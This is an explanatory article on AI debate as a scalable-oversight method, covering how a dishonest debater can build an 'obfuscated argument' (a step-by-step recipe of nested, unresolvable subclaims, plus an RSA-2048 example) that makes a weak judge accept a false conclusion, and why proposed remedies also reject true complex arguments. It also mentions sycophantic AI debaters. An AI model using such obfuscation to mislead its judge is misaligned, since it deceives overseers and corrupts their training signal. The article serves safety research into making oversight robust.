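# How rules against obfuscated arguments in AI debate can be used against true complex arguments

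## How AI debate works and what an obfuscated argument is

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or a weaker AI model judges which argued better, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that is too difficult for their supervisors to evaluate unaided. An expert can grade a short program by reading it, but doesn't have time to read a large codebase or a long research project for every training example. Researchers hope debate will let the expert reward the right answer after looking at only one small piece of the work.

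In the simplest version of AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a wrong one, and both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which makes the game zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical matter. If the claim holds, a system that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honest answers win.

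The claimant is the debater whose argument is under examination, and the critic is the debater who attacks it. Either may be honest or dishonest. An honest critic attacks false arguments and a dishonest one attacks true arguments, but the judge does not know in advance which kind is speaking.

### Following one branch

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The claimant submits a large change to a codebase and claims that the code is correct. The critic replies that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The claimant traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library, saying that the library does not behave that way. The claimant cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the production environment runs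 a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

At each turn the claimant supports a claim with smaller subclaims, and the critic chooses which one to contest. Together the claims form a tree whose leaves are statements simple enough for the judge to check. A debate follows only one branch of this tree. If every claim splits into 10 subclaims and the splitting goes six levels deep, the tree has a million leaves, but the debate reaches a single leaf after six choices. The judge can learn something about the other 999,999 from that leaf only because the critic chose it. A critic who wants to win will attack the weakest point in the argument, so if that point holds, the judge has a reason to trust the rest.

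Irving and colleagues show the same recursion with prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. Suppose a dishonest claimant says there are 173. The rules require it to say how many are in each half, and at least one of its two figures must be wrong, since the correct figures add up to 172. The critic names a half whose figure is wrong. The claimant divides that half in turn, and after ten rounds the debaters disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge tests. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a judge who can add, subtract and test a single number can settle a count over a range far too large for anyone to search.

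### Why the guarantee needed unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI system gives it a solution to check, it can handle NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs. When two debaters take turns, the judge in effect evaluates a statement of the form "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that ... the judge says yes". If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

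Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that adding a rule called cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a still larger class in which even the proofs may be exponentially long. Cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate.

Both results are about perfect play between debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented theirs as an analogy and acknowledged that no practical system would play perfectly. Assuming perfect play let them ask whether a weak judge by itself limits what debate can teach, and in theory it does not. But the results depend heavily on that assumption. Beth Barnes told Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, in 2021 that it was "a totally unreasonable assumption" about real debaters.

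Debate can fail in the prime-counting example because the critic must say which half of the range contains the false figure, and it generally has to count the primes in one half to do so. This is easy below 1,024, but the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly with the square root of the range, which is far too slow for numbers hundreds of digits long. A critic that has the correct total from a reliable table but cannot do the counting would know that the claimant is wrong but not which half to attack.

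*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says that identifying the flawed subclaims may take far more computation than producing the subclaims. This difference does not affect debaters who can solve every problem in PSPACE, but it can decide the debate when the debaters' computation is limited, as it always is in practice.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* works out how much work this adds. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each step expands into 1,000 smaller steps that a judge could check. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If the critic picks one step and the claimant expands only that one, the claimant writes about 2,000. Now suppose exactly one of the claimant's answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. The critic must check everything to be sure of catching the error, so debate no longer saves any work. If the critic checks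 only some of the steps, it can do no better than choose them at random, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes.

### Building an argument whose flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and a flaw that neither the claimant nor the critic can feasibly locate. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so the critic could probably find any flaw that the claimant could find. The claimant therefore does better with a flaw that is hidden from both.

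Barnes and Christiano give a short recipe in formal logic. The arrow ⇒ means "implies", and "X ⇒ Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Let F be the false conclusion that the claimant wants to defend.

1. The claimant picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither debater can settle. It then asserts two subclaims, A and A ⇒ F. Together they prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: if A is true, the implication fails, and if A is false, the first subclaim fails.
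2. To defend A, the claimant picks another 50% statement, B, and asserts B ⇒ A (call this leaf 1.1) and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A (leaf 1.2). Together these prove A.
3. To defend A ⇒ F, it picks a third such statement, C, and asserts C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) (leaf 2.1) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) (leaf 2.2).

The original claim now rests on four leaves, and exactly one of them is false. Which one it is depends on the statements that nobody can settle:

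| What happens to be the case | The false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1.1 |
| A is false, B is false | 1.2 |
| A is true, C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true, C is false | 2.2 |

If B and C remain 50% likely whether or not A is true, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. The claimant can split every leaf again in the same way. To support any statement X, it picks a new 50% statement Y and asserts Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both halves are true, and if X is false, exactly one half is false. The number of leaves doubles each round, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, and each is about 99.9% likely to be true.

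The inferences in this argument are all valid, so the critic has to find the one false leaf. A critic with unlimited computing power would work out whether A is true, then B or C, and reach the flaw in ten steps. A bounded critic can only pick a branch at random at each fork. It reaches the false leaf in about one debate out of 1,024, and in the others the judge finds a true statement, supposing that the judge can check a leaf. The claimant can build the argument with very little effort, but to refute it the critic would have to settle a string of questions that were chosen because they are hard. Refuting the lie is then harder than telling it, which is the reverse of what debate is claimed to ensure.

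The argument is also entirely conjunctive, so it supports its conclusion only if every leaf is true. Li and colleagues point out that a single decisive mistake is much easier to hide in such an argument than in one that depends on a majority of its subclaims, where a few errors would not overturn a comfortable majority.

A judge would be suspicious of a debater who kept saying things like (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. The recipe needs more care in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano have the claimant choose a subclaim that is probably true if the claimant's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that, if it is false and the judge assumes it anyway, it helps to prove the answer. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the claimant is either defending something true or has collected a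 set of false but relevant assumptions, from which a false conclusion follows easily.

Barnes and Christiano found this strategy through debates between people about physics problems, and they illustrate it with the difficulty of factoring a large number. How often trained AI systems would find such arguments is less clear. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a practised debater could produce more.

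Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions for which a debater can write down a whole proof that a judge with access to random numbers can check. Complexity theorists believe that MA is far smaller than PSPACE. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote that it was still unclear whether debate would work with computationally bounded debaters.

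### Two ways for the judge to be wrong

When the critic cannot point to a flaw, the judge still has to rule, and may accept an argument for a false conclusion (a false acceptance) or reject an argument for a true one (a false rejection). In training, a false acceptance rewards a system for deceiving its judge, while a false rejection punishes it for being right about something complicated.

Theorists have a pair of words for keeping these errors down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define them with two probabilities, c and s, where c is above one half and s is below it:

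- Completeness c: if the claim is true, an honest claimant convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the critic does.
- Soundness s: if the claim is false and the critic is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever the claimant does.

Completeness therefore keeps the false rejection rate at or below 1 − c, and soundness keeps the false acceptance rate at or below s. A judge could easily satisfy completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim. The definition also requires that the honest debater can succeed with limited computing time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. The 2023 protocols meet that standard, but they require the claimant to write out the full argument in steps that a human could check, rather than saving work by following a single branch.

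An obfuscated argument undermines soundness if the judge accepts whatever the critic fails to refute. In the ten-round example above, such a judge would accept the false conclusion about 99.9% of the time. Buhl and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as a draw that the dishonest debater can force. Even that is a serious problem, because debate stops giving a useful training signal if dishonest debaters can force a draw whenever they like.

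The natural response is a rule against such arguments. For example, the judge might rule against any claimant whose argument is very long when the critic insists that there is a flaw somewhere in it. This rule would stop the argument built from A, B and C. It would also stop a true complex argument, which is correct but too long for the judge to check in full, such as a correct proof of several thousand pages. A dishonest critic can insist on a flaw as firmly as an honest one, and the judge cannot read the proof to find out who is right. The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is among the more careful answers to obfuscation, but they accept that it cannot tell true arguments from false ones when the arguments depend too delicately on their subclaims, so it rejects both.

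A rule against obfuscated arguments has to make a dishonest critic who invokes it against a correct argument do worse than an honest critic who invokes it against an obfuscated one. It can only do that if some part of it depends on whether the argument is true. If no part does, we need to know how many true arguments the judge will have to reject to keep the false ones out.

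## Why both debaters can raise the same objection

Barnes and Christiano argue that when a critic insists that an argument has a flaw without locating it, the judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is obfuscated or true and complex. This similarity leads to the symmetry objection, which is that a remedy for obfuscated arguments works equally well against true complex ones.

They are specific about when the trouble arises. With an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and:

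- a small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to reach any of them;
- neither debater knows where they are, so the honest critic can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

With a true complex argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is true, and:

- the argument is so complex and conjunctive that even a fairly small number of flaws could invalidate it;
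- the argument is too large for a random search to find one of those flaws;
- the dishonest critic claims that there are enough flaws to sink the argument, but that it can't tell where they are.

They also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Perhaps the opponent wouldn't have found it, or perhaps the honest debater doesn't know whether they would have. The honest debater may also know this but have a reason that is hard to explain, such as an intuition from seeing many similar examples.

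When all this holds, the judge faces a complicated argument in both the true and the obfuscated case. The debaters disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument. A step the judge inspects is always correct in the true argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a number 2,048 binary digits long. It is the product of two very large primes, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Barnes and Christiano imagine two debaters arguing about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

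The honest debater runs a primality test T, which can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸ = 256 by 9 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 9 isn't prime without using its factor 3. The honest debater reports that T finds RSA-2048 composite, then proves that T is reliable in two steps, first showing that a lemma L is true and then that L implies T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

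The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true.

The example needs a small correction, because one prime factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root and the other is above it, so a critic could tell which claim is false by comparing X with the square root. If both debaters look only for the smaller factor, among the numbers up to the square root, then exactly one claim is false and the critic doesn't know which.

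A critic who always knew which half was false could factor RSA-2048 by attacking that half and making the dishonest debater split it again, reaching the factor after about 1,024 rounds. If the critic has to guess each time, the chance of reaching the factor is about one in 2¹⁰²⁴, so the judge would almost certainly end up checking a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048.

The honest debater can only say that the primality test shows the number is composite, so one of the two claims must be wrong, but that it doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can answer the proof in the same way, by saying that either L is false or L doesn't imply that T is reliable, but that it doesn't know which.

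Barnes and Christiano don't think this pair would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the primality proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The failure to find a mistake would then be strong evidence for the proof and almost none for the claims about X. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof isn't very long. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about their protocol, she attributed the difference to the debaters' mathematical concepts, which let them tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct.

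The judge could also ban arguments that resemble the one about X. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases where the false argument has no such recognizable features. They point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### What happened in the physics debates

The evidence for such cases comes from debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019 and 2020. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first year. Two people who understood the physics stood in for the AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

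The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The questions need little mathematics, but they confuse people who don't know the subject.

At first the debaters wrote free text and online workers judged the transcripts. The team then tried very capable judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team moved to structured rounds. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to the other's claims. One contested objection then became the subject of the next round. If a critic could not show a flaw in an argument, the rules treated the argument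 as correct.

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that the water from one pipe would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't point to the step that failed, even though she knew everything the dishonest debater knew.

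For the later debates, the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected for careful readers who weren't physicists. Barnes and Christiano then drew obfuscated argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Nobody could tell at the early branches which half held the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without reading every node. A reader of their post noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball problem were those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt evenly over the parts.

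They also drew two partial trees for honest arguments, which turned out to be just as unwieldy. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The person who drew it thought that the honest debater would probably lose if the debate came down to one particular node, and would have to restructure that part of the argument.

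In the 30-node tree, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano note that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, which they thought was probably too much to ask. The threshold is this high because they used a logarithmic score, which measures how strongly the leaf's truth or falsity favours one debater's probability over the other's. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater gains very little if the leaf is true and loses a lot if it is false. The judge therefore has to be about 98.9% sure of the leaf before the honest debater has the higher expected score.

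These small disagreements compound over a long argument. If 30 independent steps must all hold and each is 96% likely to hold, the whole argument is only 29% likely to hold. If each step is 99.9% likely to hold, the whole argument is 97% likely to hold. The debaters can therefore disagree sharply about whether to trust the argument while nearly agreeing on every step the judge might check.

The strength of the physics evidence is open to dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in that work, and suspect that debaters will tend towards it in some settings. The pipes question supports that view. The trees are weaker evidence, because Barnes and Christiano built them deliberately and had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. They also found the tactic less clearly useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has plenty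 of other tricks. In her 2025 comment, Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters might have been using the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Why the usual signs of dishonesty fail

The judge could learn to spot obfuscated arguments if they looked different from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano consider two ways they might look different.

Obfuscated arguments are long, complicated and conjunctive, but honest arguments can be too, as the physics trees show. Many true conclusions depend on a long series of steps that must all be right, and a layperson needs more steps than an expert because each of the expert's concepts has to be explained or replaced.

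An obfuscated argument also has little to do with how the claimant reached its answer, since the claimant chose the answer first and built the argument afterwards. But honest debaters often have to do something similar. An expert may reach the answer through shortcuts and instincts that a layperson has no reason to accept. In the debate, the expert must either justify those shortcuts or make a longer argument that doesn't use them. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident in a reasonable time.

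An expert sometimes finds a false argument suspicious but can't locate the flaw. Barnes gave Filan the example of mechanics, where she might notice that a debater was avoiding an argument from energy, which is usually simpler, and working through the forces instead. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Debate judges are in the same position by design. The honest debater can report the suspicion, but if it comes from having solved a lot of physics problems, the judge has no way to check it. A dishonest critic can claim to find a true argument suspicious for the same kind of reason.

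### What an objection is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a more exact account of the judge's position. Call an argument correct if every step in it holds and flawed if at least one doesn't. When the critic objects that there is a flaw somewhere, the odds that the argument is correct change as follows:

odds after the objection = odds before × P(objection | correct) ÷ P(objection | flawed)

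Suppose critics always object to flawed arguments but object to only 60% of correct ones, so that P(objection | correct) is 0.6. After hearing an objection, a judge who began at even odds would move to odds of 0.6 to 1 that the argument is correct, lowering their belief in it from 50% to 37.5%.

But a dishonest critic has no reason to leave 40% of correct arguments unchallenged, because a critic who doesn't object to a correct argument loses. If objecting carries no penalty, the critic will object every time. The probability of an objection is then 100% whether or not the argument is correct, so the ratio is 1 and the judge's odds don't change. The claimant's reassurance doesn't help the judge either, because every claimant will say that a flaw is unlikely.

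Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019. They noted that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. They weren't sure how a judge should interpret an objection, or the lack of one, because that depends on when debaters choose to object, and debaters choose based on how the judge will interpret it.

The judge can get some evidence by checking steps. Let p be the judge's belief, before any checks, that the argument is correct, and let d be the probability that the checks would find a flaw if there were one. If they find nothing, then:

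P(correct | no flaw found) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Take an argument with 1,000 steps and at most one flaw, and a judge who begins at 50%. Twenty random checks would find the flaw 2% of the time, so d = 0.02. When all twenty come back clean, the judge's belief rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98), or about 50.5%. More checks help slowly:

| Steps checked, all clean | Belief that the argument is correct |
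|---|---|
| 20 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90.9% |
| 990 | 99.0% |

By the bottom of the table, debate no longer saves any work. Barnes and Christiano say that anyone who can run that many checks might as well have both debaters write out their entire proofs, then check them with a model trained to imitate a human checker.

The judge's belief rises with d, which can be large even when the judge makes few checks. If a false conclusion would require 100 of the 1,000 steps to be flawed, twenty clean checks raise the judge's belief from 50% to about 89%. This is why Barnes and Christiano say that random checking is enough when an argument is small, or when it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The formula also explains their caveat about RSA-2048. If mathematicians would find an error in the primality proof 95% of the time, their failure to find one raises a 50% belief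 to about 95%. For the argument about X, d is close to zero, so the judge's belief barely changes.

### A test for remedies

Every remedy tells the judge to rule based on something observable, such as an objection, the argument's length, or the result of some checks. If that observation is equally likely whether the argument is true and complex or false and obfuscated, the judge will accept both kinds of argument at the same rate, however the judge uses it. If that rate is a, the false acceptance rate is a and the false rejection rate is 1 − a, so the two add up to 100%.

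A judge who cannot tell obfuscated arguments from true complex ones does no better than a coin toss. A strict rule that accepts only 10% of obfuscated arguments will also reject 90% of the true complex ones, and a lenient rule that accepts most of the true ones will also accept most of the obfuscated ones. The judge can always avoid false acceptances by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects true complex arguments. That is why Barnes said in 2025 that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness, meaning whether true arguments can win.

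To do better, the judge needs evidence that is more likely if the argument is correct than if it is flawed, or vice versa. The size of that difference limits how much better the judge can do. When the judge checks 20 steps of the 1,000-step argument, the chance of finding no flaw is 100% if the argument is correct and 98% if it has a single flaw. Using these checks alone, the judge can reduce the sum of the two error rates (rejecting a correct argument and accepting a flawed one) to 98% at best.

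If evidence takes more effort to produce for a false claim than for a true one, honest claimants may be more likely to supply it. Suppose the judge asks for evidence that takes one unit of effort to produce for a true claim and ten for a false one, and winning is worth five units. Only honest claimants will supply it. If it takes one unit for either claim, both honest and dishonest claimants will supply it, and if it takes ten for either, neither will.

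A remedy can escape the symmetry objection only if the evidence it relies on is more likely, or easier to produce, when the argument is false than when it is true, or vice versa. For a rule about what critics say, the comparison is between an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument and a dishonest critic facing a true complex one.

A rule that the OpenAI team had already adopted shows how the test works. To stop dishonest debaters from steering a debate into irrelevant questions, the team deducted a few points from a debater's score for choosing which claim to pursue next. An honest critic who knows where the flaw is wins those points back by reaching it. A dishonest critic of a correct argument loses them because there is no flaw to find.

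An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know which choices lead to the false leaf. In the example with ten rounds and 1,024 leaves, suppose each choice carries a fee of one point. The honest critic would give up ten points for a one-in-1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf, which is worthwhile only if winning earns more than 10,240 points. For any smaller prize, a fee that deters the dishonest critic also deters the honest one.

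## Objecting that an argument is too complex to check

A complexity objection is a critic's claim that an argument is too complex to trust, made without pointing to a flaw. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument has little else to say, but a dishonest critic can raise the same objection to a true complex argument. The objection's effect on the debate therefore depends heavily on what penalty the critic must accept, or what the critic must show, before it counts.

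### When the objection is free

Suppose the judge must reject any argument that the critic calls too complex, unless the judge can check all of it. Since objecting carries no penalty, honest critics will object to every obfuscated argument, and dishonest critics will object to every true complex one. The judge will then never accept a false argument that is too complex to check, but will also reject every true one.

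The judge could learn something from the objection if dishonest critics sometimes conceded instead of raising it. Today's models might concede, because AI debaters tend to be sycophantic and too eager to agree, as David Africa writes in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 LessWrong post by a former competitive debater. But training would probably remove this tendency. In the protocol under discussion, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, points out in the same thread that conceding makes no sense in this protocol unless something rewards it.

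Africa also describes how debaters in human tournaments misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward them. Debaters would be even more tempted to misuse "too complex to check", since it is true of every argument that is too long for the judge.

The post mostly discusses critics that learned through self-play to save their best criticism for the last turn, when nobody could answer it. It suggests borrowing a rule from American policy debate, which bars new arguments from the final speeches. Elasky proposes a version for free-text AI debates, in which debaters must make each argument in their first speech or in direct reply to something new. That would stop a critic from raising a complexity objection for the first time at the end, but it wouldn't make the objection more informative, because a critic could still raise it in the first speech without finding a flaw.

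Barnes and Christiano found a way for the honest critic to state the objection more precisely. Suppose the argument depends on subclaims A and B, and the critic knows that one of them is false but not which. If it says each is 50% likely, the judge may conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true, even though the critic knows the chance is zero. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, the critic estimates the probability of B assuming that A is true, so it can say 50% for A and 0% for B.

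A dishonest critic can give the same two numbers for a correct argument, and following B down to a single leaf is very unlikely to show the judge which critic is honest.

### Charging for objections that fail

The judge could make the critic pay whenever it objects and can't show a flaw. Suppose that winning the debate is worth 1,000 points and that a critic who stays silent loses and gets nothing. Let:

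- *q* be the chance that the critic can show the judge a flaw;
- *u* be the chance that the judge rejects the argument anyway when the critic can't show one;
- *f* be the price of an objection that doesn't produce a flaw.

The critic's expected payoff from objecting is then:

1,000*q* + (1 − *q*)(1,000*u* − *f*)

Objecting is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means that:

*f* < 1,000*u* + 1,000*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

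The only quantity here that depends on the flaw is *q*, since a judge who can't tell the two kinds of argument apart will have the same *u* for both. If *u* is 50%, the highest prices that critics would risk are:

| Critic | Chance of showing a flaw | Highest price worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, facing an ordinary flawed argument | 90% | 9,500 points |
| Honest, facing an obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves | about 0.1% | about 501 points |
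| Dishonest, facing a true complex argument | 0% | 500 points |

A penalty for objecting works well when the flaws are ordinary. At 600 points, it stops dishonest critics from objecting to correct arguments, while honest critics who can probably find the flaw still object. But it also stops honest critics from objecting to obfuscated arguments, because they are unlikely to find the flaw.

If the penalty for objecting is below 500, both critics object and the judge rejects about half of the arguments of each kind. If it is above 501, neither critic objects and the judge accepts every argument. The false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to about 100% in both cases.

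If a designer set the number of points a critic risks by objecting between 500 and 501, only the honest critic would object at first. The judge would learn that every objection was honest and start upholding them all, so *u* would rise to 100%. A dishonest critic would then be willing to risk up to 1,000 points and would start objecting again.

Making the critic lose the debate if the objection fails does not solve this, because a critic facing a correct argument is already losing and has nothing more to lose. A rule that Barnes and colleagues proposed for teams of two had the same problem. A debater could accuse an opponent of changing an answer to suit the later debate. The opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part, then answered the same question. If the accuser's partner correctly guessed which answer came from whom, the accuser's team won the debate.

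A reader pointed out that a dishonest team should make the accusation as soon as its chance of winning fell below 50%, even if a wrong guess lost the debate, because a blind guess would be right half the time. The discussion of the rule led to the stricter requirement that a spurious accusation should have almost no chance of winning. For complexity objections, this means *u* must be close to zero, but then an honest critic of an obfuscated argument also has almost no chance of winning.

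#### What recursion payments were for

The OpenAI team's penalty for choosing the next claim is of this kind. Barnes and Christiano call it a recursion payment and introduced it to stop debates from looping. Under an earlier rule, a random draw decided which debater chose the next claim. A dishonest debater could return to the same question every time it won the draw, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could understand.

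With recursion payments, each debater says at the end of a round whether it will give up a small part of its score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses where the debate goes next. If both will, one is picked at random to choose. A debater who keeps arguing in circles loses a little of its score every round and gains nothing in return.

Elasky suggests that the claimant could also use these payments to add a round when a critic says something badly wrong in what would have been the last turn. The claimant can then explain why it's wrong. This works because the claimant already knows what to say. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know what to say, so paying for more rounds only lets it make more guesses. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that their rules, including the payments, don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

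#### Charging for being wrong

A penalty for making this objection would separate honest critics from dishonest ones if it depended on whether the argument was correct, rather than on whether the critic could show a flaw. Honest critics know that the conclusion is false, so they could risk the penalty without knowing where the flaw is. The judge would have to find out, at least occasionally, whether the argument was correct.

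For example, the judge could uphold every complexity objection but pick 1% of the disputed arguments at random and have every step checked. If a checked argument turned out to be correct, the critic would lose the debate and receive a penalty. A dishonest critic would win 1,000 points 99% of the time and receive the penalty 1% of the time, so any penalty above 99,000 points would deter it. An honest critic would never be penalized if the checks were reliable.

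The symmetry objection doesn't apply to this scheme, because a full check gives different results for correct and flawed arguments, but the checking takes a lot of work. If each argument had a million steps, it would average 10,000 steps per disputed argument. The scheme also requires arguments that somebody can write out in full, and debate was meant to handle arguments too large for that. A training process might also find it hard to learn from very large fines that are almost never imposed.

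### Testing a claim of ignorance

Irving and colleagues expected some questions to be beyond debate, either because the debaters wouldn't know the answer or because the debate would take too long. They worried that debate would produce wrong answers to these questions, with nothing to distinguish them from right ones. They therefore suggested that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the question is too hard.

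In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this claim if he names an advantage of Bali and Alice can't name an advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable with Bob's.

The test is clearer in a board game. Suppose the question is who wins from a certain position, and the debaters have only 100 moves. Alice says the game will take more than 100 moves to resolve, and must then back this up by playing. Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the game could be decided quickly. If Alice is still playing after 100 moves, she has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate.

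This is much better than a free objection, because Alice can't hold off a loss just by saying it is far away. If Bob has a forced win in 30 moves and can find it, Alice can't keep the game going for 100, so her false claim fails.

Alice also can't win merely by pointing out that the game could be long. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. One player wants a high final value and the other wants a low one, and the debate is about whether the final value is at most 4. The debaters may play only two moves, though both trees contain lines three moves long.

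- In one tree, the low player can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves. This settles the question, so a plea of ignorance fails even though longer lines exist.
- In the other tree, the value is 5, but it depends on a line three moves long. The high player heads down that line and runs out of moves before the end. The low player could only avoid it by accepting a 10, which is worse, so the plea succeeds.

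Professional Go games very rarely last more than 400 moves, but one can construct artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷. These artificial games don't affect how quickly a strong player can win from an ordinary position.

Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if a debater can successfully plead ignorance on any question. They say we could only partly measure whether the balance was right. We would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that debate stopped being useful. But we might not notice if she answered when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out.

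#### Where the test stops working

The test depends on the players being able to find the short wins that exist. If Bob has a win in 30 moves but can't find it, Alice may survive for 100 moves and pass the test with a false plea. Obfuscated arguments can succeed because of the same limitation.

To use the test against obfuscated arguments, we would have the critic plead that the argument can't be resolved and the claimant try to resolve it. We would then have to decide what counts as resolving it. A board game has rules that say who has won, but an argument can be much less clear. Suppose the debaters follow one branch and the judge finds that its leaf is true:

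- If one true leaf is enough to defeat the plea, a claimant with a true complex argument will always succeed. But so will a claimant with the 1,024-leaf obfuscated argument in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, and the judge will falsely accept it.
- If the claimant has to settle the whole argument, neither claimant can do it within the limit. The judge will correctly reject the obfuscated argument and falsely reject the true one.

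When the critic can't steer towards a flaw, the judge can still learn from the test that these debaters won't settle the question in the time they have. An honest system should report this, but it can be equally true whether the conclusion is correct or incorrect.

If the judge declared a draw when a critic successfully pleaded that an argument was too complex to check, instead of giving the critic a win, a dishonest critic of a true complex argument would still do better by pleading than by conceding. If a draw is worth 500 points, the critic would get 500 instead of zero. A draw is still attractive given Irving and colleagues' worry about misleading answers, because it doesn't endorse either side.

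### Debating whether the argument is obfuscated

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that an honest debater who suspects the opponent's argument is obfuscated should start a debate about whether it is. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step.

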